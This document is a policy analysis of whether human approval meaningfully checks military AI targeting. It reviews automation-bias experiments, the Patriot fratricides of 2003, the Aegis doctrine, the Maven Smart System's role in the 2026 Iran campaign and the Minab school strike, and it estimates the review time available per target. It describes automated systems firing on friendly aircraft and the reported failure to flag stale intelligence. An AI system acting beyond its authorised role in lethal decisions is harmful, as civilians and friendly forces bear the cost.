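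People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. However, the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the machine rather than mistakes.

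In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could match the aircraft against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages make both groups look more reliable than they were, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

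This is encouraging evidence that future officers can resist bad advice, but it doesn't prove that military training is the reason. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, by which time AI tools were much more common. Also, fewer than half of the cadets invited volunteered to take part.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the 516 cadet rounds analysed are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch.

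### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest military study found aversion to AI rather than automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI targeting system (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, according to Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

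This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because the study compared sources of information, not right and wrong recommendations. An officer who distrusts all software equally will reject good targets along with bad ones. Closing the gap between human and machine sources improves oversight only if the extra detail helps officers tell which recommendations are wrong.

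The Australian Army funded a smaller study that included wrong AI recommendations. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips lasting about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person emerged holding either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly, even when the researchers blurred the footage for a second group.

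The labels therefore had no measurable effect on decisions, whether they were right or wrong. In one series of clear clips, when the label was incorrect, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent if a person in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 percent if the person held an unusually shaped camera. In the camera clips, then, trainees usually shot someone who was unarmed. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the labels. An earlier Australian pilot had suggested that labels do have some influence, though the Australian Army Research Centre concluded from it that people may not always believe an AI's data.

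In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at two US war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal role and some human control. This suggests that officers do not trust AI uncritically, but the survey measured their attitudes, not what they would do with a target on the screen.

### Why people defer, and why they stop looking

Expertise does not remove automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures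 were 82 and 46 percent. These were professionals doing a familiar task with the image in front of them, so being able to check a suggestion doesn't guarantee that people will check it properly.

The ten correct suggestions matter because people tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore make the human check less effective.

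A more accurate program may still be better overall, even if the officer supervising it catches fewer errors. Suppose a targeting program makes ten errors in 100 recommendations and the officer catches five, leaving five wrong targets. If an improved program makes only two errors and the officer catches neither, two wrong targets get through. But the officer now contributes nothing to accuracy, so the oversight would be nominal even if the government still cited the officer's approval as a safeguard.

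Visible mistakes have the opposite effect. Many of the Australian trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first error they noticed, even though later labels were sometimes correct. In war, an officer may never learn that a target was wrong, and so may not become more cautious.

Turning the software off may not restore independent judgment either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. If the same happens in a military headquarters, an officer who has spent months confirming a program's targets could repeat its mistakes without it.

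People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine that is right. Singer presented the USS Vincennes shootdown as a failure to challenge the computer. Kahn and colleagues say instead that the Aegis system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. The remedy depends on which account is correct, since encouraging the crew to overrule the machine would not have helped if the machine was right.

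An officer may also check less carefully if the software, the analyst who prepared the data and the commander all seem to share the blame for a mistake. The experiments provide little evidence of this. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future studies raise the stakes to see whether participants shift blame onto the AI.

One military study suggests that advice from a person can be as influential as advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians,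 28 of those 30 changed again.

The dilemma had no correct answer. Every group also received advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds even without it. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that an officer's moral judgment is a stable check on a recommendation. It also suggests that replacing software with a human adviser would not by itself make officers more independent.

### Too little time and too many targets

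Speed and workload are central to the argument that oversight will erode, but these experiments tested them only lightly. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers on the AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of time. Its shortest limit was seven seconds, more than twice the hypothetical brigade's three seconds per vehicle. Some Australian trainees found their 20-second clips too slow, and the researchers suspect that the slow pace made them rely less on the labels.

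Evidence on supervising several vehicles is also limited. The two-drone research that Singer cited supports the concern about overload, but it measured general performance rather than how many wrong targets the operators would have approved. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a fighter pilot supervising drones might overlook a civilian aircraft on a rapidly generated target list. This is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result.

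The number of recommendations could matter even if every one is lawful. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Armed forces have often spared lawful targets partly because they could not find or attack them all, and software removes some of that limit. An officer could therefore check each target competently and still approve far more destruction. No experiment here tested this, since participants in the aircraft and drone tasks made only 10 or 12 decisions each.

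### What helps people catch errors

Information about a system's testing can change how people use it. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The difference appeared with both AI and human advisers. The comparable group of civilians made almost no distinction. Such information helps only if it is accurate, and cadets who trusted a well-tested system more would have been more exposed to its remaining errors.

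According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even when they had been told that the system was unreliable. So training probably has to include practice at finding the machine's errors as well as lessons about its limits. The West Point result is consistent with this, but cadets were not randomly assigned to training.

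Explanations can help people or mislead them. The extra detail in the Israeli experiments reduced aversion and, according to the researchers, led people to evaluate more thoughtfully. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people question an answer and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen that lists three reasons for attacking a building is therefore less useful than one that also lets the officer inspect the original footage.

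Researchers have also tried making people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of people matching faces, points to preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In an experiment on planning healthy meals, Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with measures designed to make people think more analytically. But the participants in the drone simulations also decided first, and most still reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably does little to prevent over-reliance when people have no evidence to support their initial answer.

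The most promising explanation for the studies' different results is that only some participants had independent evidence. The West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft, and the Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, whereas participants in the drone simulation had only their memory of a brief image. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A better test would give trained targeting staff the same wrong recommendations, with and without access to a second source.

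### The distance from a laboratory to a war

Most participants in these experiments were civilians, students or clinicians, not trained crews. Participants in the Israeli study came closest to real targeting staff, but their decisions were still simulated. Simulated stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may agree with a machine more readily when mistakes have no consequences, a possibility raised in the face-matching study, or check more carefully because they know researchers are watching. In combat, people supervising machines would also face tiredness, fear and commanders who want quick approvals.

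Organisations can also create problems that do not appear in tests of individuals. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who did so would be following orders, so training officers to resist automation bias would not solve the problem.

None of the studies followed a military organisation for years, so none can show whether oversight erodes. The three-month cadet study measured moral judgments only at the end. To detect erosion, researchers would have to repeatedly insert known errors into the same unit's training exercises and check whether officers caught a smaller share as they grew used to the software.

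### Which official safeguards have support

American and British policies both rely on training, usable interfaces and testing. The experiments support some of these measures better than others.

| Safeguard | Place in the policies | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Training operators in a system's abilities and limits | Both countries | Moderate: cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but training may not be the cause |
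| Interfaces that help people understand the system | Both countries | Mixed: detail reduced aversion among Israeli personnel, but poor explanations can increase misplaced trust |
| Telling staff that AI produced the information | Britain requires labels | Some: Israeli personnel treated human and AI sources differently, though not necessarily more accurately |
| Realistic testing | Both countries | Indirect: the experiments show why tests must include the operators as well as the software |
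| A second source of information | Good practice in Britain; no general American requirement | Promising: people resisted errors better in some tasks that let them check, but no study here isolated the effect |
| Human approval without further conditions | Can satisfy either policy in some cases | Weak: participants in the drone simulations had the final say and usually reversed their answers when the robot disagreed |

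## What military operations show

Military crews have supervised automatic weapons in war for decades and have fired real missiles, which no participant in a laboratory experiment had to do. Official inquiries examined some of the crews' worst mistakes. The evidence on newer targeting software is weaker because most of it comes from anonymous officials, companies that sell the software, or commanders describing their own campaigns.

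### Patriot and Aegis

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer tracks objects on radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, chose to fire.

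A British board of inquiry reported on the case in 2004 and found several causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the threat from Iraq justified.
- The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working.
- The battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, so it had little contact with units that might have recognised the aircraft.
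- The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. A person made the final decision, but the oversight was close to nominal. The crew had the authority to refuse, but they had only a minute to use it and no good second source to check.

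Automatic mode played a more direct part on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the system was tracking what it had classified as a ballistic missile, and a headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready. Scharre writes that the officer who gave the order meant only to prepare for a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

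In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that operators had learned to trust the software, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare classification error could endanger some of them.

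The board recommended giving operators more control, which is evidence that armed forces do not always reduce the human role. But the recommendation alone does not show lasting change, and John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for years, argued in 2017 that their training still did not give them the expertise to supervise the system.

According to Scharre, the Navy's Aegis crews handle automation differently from the Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust the computer's judgment over their own. Aegis officers write rules, called doctrine statements, that set which kinds of object the computer may engage and under what conditions, and they adapt these rules to the ship's mission. Crews rehearse the rules together and think of the computer as carrying out the captain's intentions. A sailor has to turn a physical key before any missile can launch.

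This comparison suggests that doctrine and training affect how much control people keep over similar technology. But the comparison rests largely on interviews and visits, and Aegis crews also make serious mistakes. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected.

Lessons from air defence may not transfer well to newer software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that modern AI is trained rather than programmed, so its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. The group worries about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to cities and ground combat.

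### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to automate the search of drone video, which analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching. The project led to the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, which combines many sources of intelligence on one screen. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how staff can plan a strike in the system by clicking, dragging and dropping. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

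People still compile the intelligence records that the software uses, decide which recommendations to accept, approve the strikes and launch the weapons. Public accounts include little detail about what happens between a recommendation and an approval, such as whether an officer opens the original imagery.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has given the fullest official description. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He said Maven had over 50,000 users, from deployed operators to the president.

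Stanley said that the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Semafor reported that the time needed to plan strikes had fallen from hours or days to minutes. These figures probably measure different steps. None of them shows how long a person spends checking whether the software has identified a target correctly.

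Maven has been a programme of record since March 2026, but that status does not mean anyone has tested how well officers catch its errors. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. The software has changed since then, and its use in the Iran campaign went well beyond recognising vehicles, so those figures do not measure its accuracy in 2026.

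CSIS describes Maven as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces, but notes that it was built to display intelligence, not to plan missions or direct thousands of drones. If the Pentagon extends it to those tasks, the software will come closer to controlling weapons.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, also counted at least 157 dead, while Iranian officials reported 175.

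The physical evidence supports the same conclusion. Just Security reports that video showed a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base next door that day, and that experts consulted by news organisations found fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States was the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

The American government has been slower to accept responsibility. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told senators that an American bomb may have destroyed the school (Miami Herald (2026)). As of June, Airwars had found no official admission. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, the independent inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official in that report blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali (2026),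 *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October.

Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from journalists quoting anonymous officials. They agree that the main failure was old data. The school was once inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard base, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. American records still listed the site as military, even though the school had its own website.

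The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but that the note was missed because the relevant computer systems were not connected. As a later check, intelligence officers are supposed to compare out-of-date Defense Intelligence Agency data with another agency's imagery before a strike, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog.

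Accounts differ on whether AI played a part in the US strike on the Minab school. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people and outdated data. In April, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* noted reporting that the strike had not necessarily used the parts of Maven that ran on Anthropic's Claude.

In September Bloomberg published the most detailed account so far, citing people involved in the unpublished review. As EconoTimes summarises it, Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the software's recommendations too much. According to another summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), some had expected Maven to flag the stale intelligence, but it did not. If so, they took the lack of a warning as a sign that a person or the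 software had checked the intelligence.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in denying fault, and officials under investigation have an interest in blaming a supplier, so neither account should settle the matter before the inquiry is published.

The two versions can be reconciled, because software at Minab may have passed on an old mistake faster and made it look more reliable. Old records could have led to the same attack without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because targeting staff had relied on outdated maps and databases. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures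 by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

The Pentagon also had fewer people working to reduce civilian harm. It had hired about 166 by 2024, according to Lawfare, but Bloomberg reported that fewer than 20 remained and that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the school site. In a May hearing, Cooper confirmed that Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, Office of Senator Mark Kelly). He said the other nine had moved to other roles and that reducing civilian harm had become part of the command's culture.

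Kelly asked Cooper whether he would reinstate staff if the inquiry found an error in the targeting process, and Cooper called the question hypothetical. Palantir, meanwhile, added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This could prevent another Minab, but it adds another automated check when staff already trust software too much, and it may encourage them to rely even more on the absence of a warning.

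### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses for the hearing, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None appeared for the Pentagon or Palantir, so the testimony is better treated as expert criticism than as evidence of what happened inside Central Command. The hearing also put less pressure on officials than one before the armed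 services committees would have, because the commission cannot legislate.

### How many minutes for each target

A rough calculation can test whether staff had time for a real check:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

Bloomberg reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley put the total for the campaign at 13,000 targets, and Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026) hearing that his forces had met their objectives in under 40 days. No public source gives the number of reviewers, so the table assumes 1, 10 or 100 posts, each staffed around the clock. It also assumes that one person reviews each target and that the strikes took the full 40 days.

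| Review posts (assumed) | 1,000 targets checked in 24 hours | 1,000 targets checked over 72 hours | 13,000 targets checked over 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 43 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7.2 hours | 7.4 hours |

The middle column is there because staff normally prepare the first day's targets in advance. Bloomberg reported that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, which left staff less time than in earlier wars, but the 72-hour figure is an assumption.

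Cooper told Kelly that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people took part in the process. If 100 of them had independently checked targets, they would have had time for careful work. But those people presumably included weapons specialists, lawyers and planners, who had different jobs. If every target needed five separate checks, each check would get a fifth of the time in the table.

The numbers look much worse for civilian-harm review. One specialist working a 12-hour day on 1,000 targets would have 43 seconds for each, while the original team of ten would have had just over seven minutes. On those figures, the command could not have given every target a specialist review on the first day, even if its policy required one.

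A peacetime example is closer to the hypothetical brigade whose officers spend three seconds on each vehicle. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. She also reported that a cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the work of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people made all 1,000 decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The hourly rate was a goal in exercises and included decisions to dismiss targets, so it does not show how staff worked in the Iran campaign.

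Averages can also hide how people divide their time between targets. An officer might approve an attack on a missile launcher in open desert within seconds and spend an hour on a building in a town. More time does not help much if the officer can check only the old record. Semafor pointed out that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab site was military. This fits experimental evidence that people resist errors better when they have something independent to check.

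### British systems in use and on trial

The British Army's closest equivalent to Maven is Asgard, a network of sensors, software and weapons that it tried out in Estonia in 2025. The Ministry of Defence said that Asgard could cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes. That year's Strategic Defence Review promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. In September 2025 the ministry announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for planning and targeting.

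These official announcements describe what the systems are meant to do, and are weak evidence about human control. A trial can easily measure the time to a strike, but the ministry has not said whether the trial in Estonia also measured how many wrong targets the officers caught. The rulebook JSP 936, including its requirement to record where people are involved, should apply to all of these systems.

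Brimstone, an older British missile, is a more encouraging example. The first version, which the Royal Air Force (RAF) began using in 2005, could fly into an area and find armoured vehicles with its own radar. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required closer human control, so the RAF bought a version with added laser guidance, which let a person mark the exact target.

The older option remained available after the change. In September 2011, RAF Tornados in Libya fired a salvo of the radar-only missiles at a group of armoured vehicles. The crews chose the group, and the missiles found individual vehicles within it. Under the American definitions, this would probably count as semi-autonomous use, because the crews had selected a specific group of targets.

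### Weapons that select their own targets

Both countries have long used automatic weapons for defence, such as the Phalanx gun on US and Royal Navy ships. In 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate USS *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode when it fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship USS *Missouri*. Several rounds hit the battleship, but nobody was hurt.

There is much less evidence of either country attacking with a weapon that selects its own targets. Cooper testified that American forces had used low-cost one-way attack drones against Iran, but did not say how their targets were selected. Many such drones fly to coordinates that a person has entered. Stanley described Swarm Forge, a newer Pentagon project, as a "semi-autonomous" swarm still in testing. Neither government is known to have confirmed an offensive attack in which a weapon chose a target that no person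 had selected, individually or as part of a group.

In the 1990s the Navy withdrew a weapon of roughly this kind, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search an area of sea for enemy vessels. The Navy had carried it since the early 1980s but never fired one in combat. One problem was that commanders could not be sure the missile would find the intended warship rather than another vessel. Like Brimstone, this case suggests that practical worries about hitting the wrong target can limit autonomy, although the end of the Cold War had also made the missile less useful.

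There is still almost no public record of senior reviews. The Pentagon has not published a list of weapons approved, refused or given a waiver, and the waiver reports that Congress now requires go to the defence committees, not to the public.

### Human approval in two accounts

Officials say people remain in charge. Cooper said American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but insisted that humans approved the strike, according to the news aggregator Particle News. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He was giving his own assessment, not reporting the inquiry's findings. When Senator Mark Kelly raised the need for humans in the loop at another hearing, a defence official answered that every system must comply with the law of armed conflict, according to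 a transcript from his office. Kelly replied that the law might not be clear on the matter.

Critics mostly accept that a person approved the strikes, but they complain that the approval did not protect anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The critics have the stronger case on this point. An officer may well have approved the attack on the school, but if the officer saw a recommendation based on an old record and had no recent image to check it against, the approval added very little protection.

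It is harder to say how typical Minab was. In an exchange reported by Truthout, Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation out of 13,629 munitions. That count cannot serve as an error rate for human and machine together, because the command has not looked into many of the alleged errors. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about reports of strikes on 22 schools, Cooper said nobody had corroborated them. He acknowledged that the military had not investigated press reports of strikes on other civilian targets.

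The most important figures are secret. The Decoder reported that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, close to the number American forces reportedly struck. If both figures referred to the same list, officers would have rejected almost nothing. But some strikes may have come from other lists, and nobody has published how many recommendations officers refused, how long they took or what they could see. The Minab inquiry may not answer those questions when the Pentagon releases it, because investigators set out to explain one strike. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.
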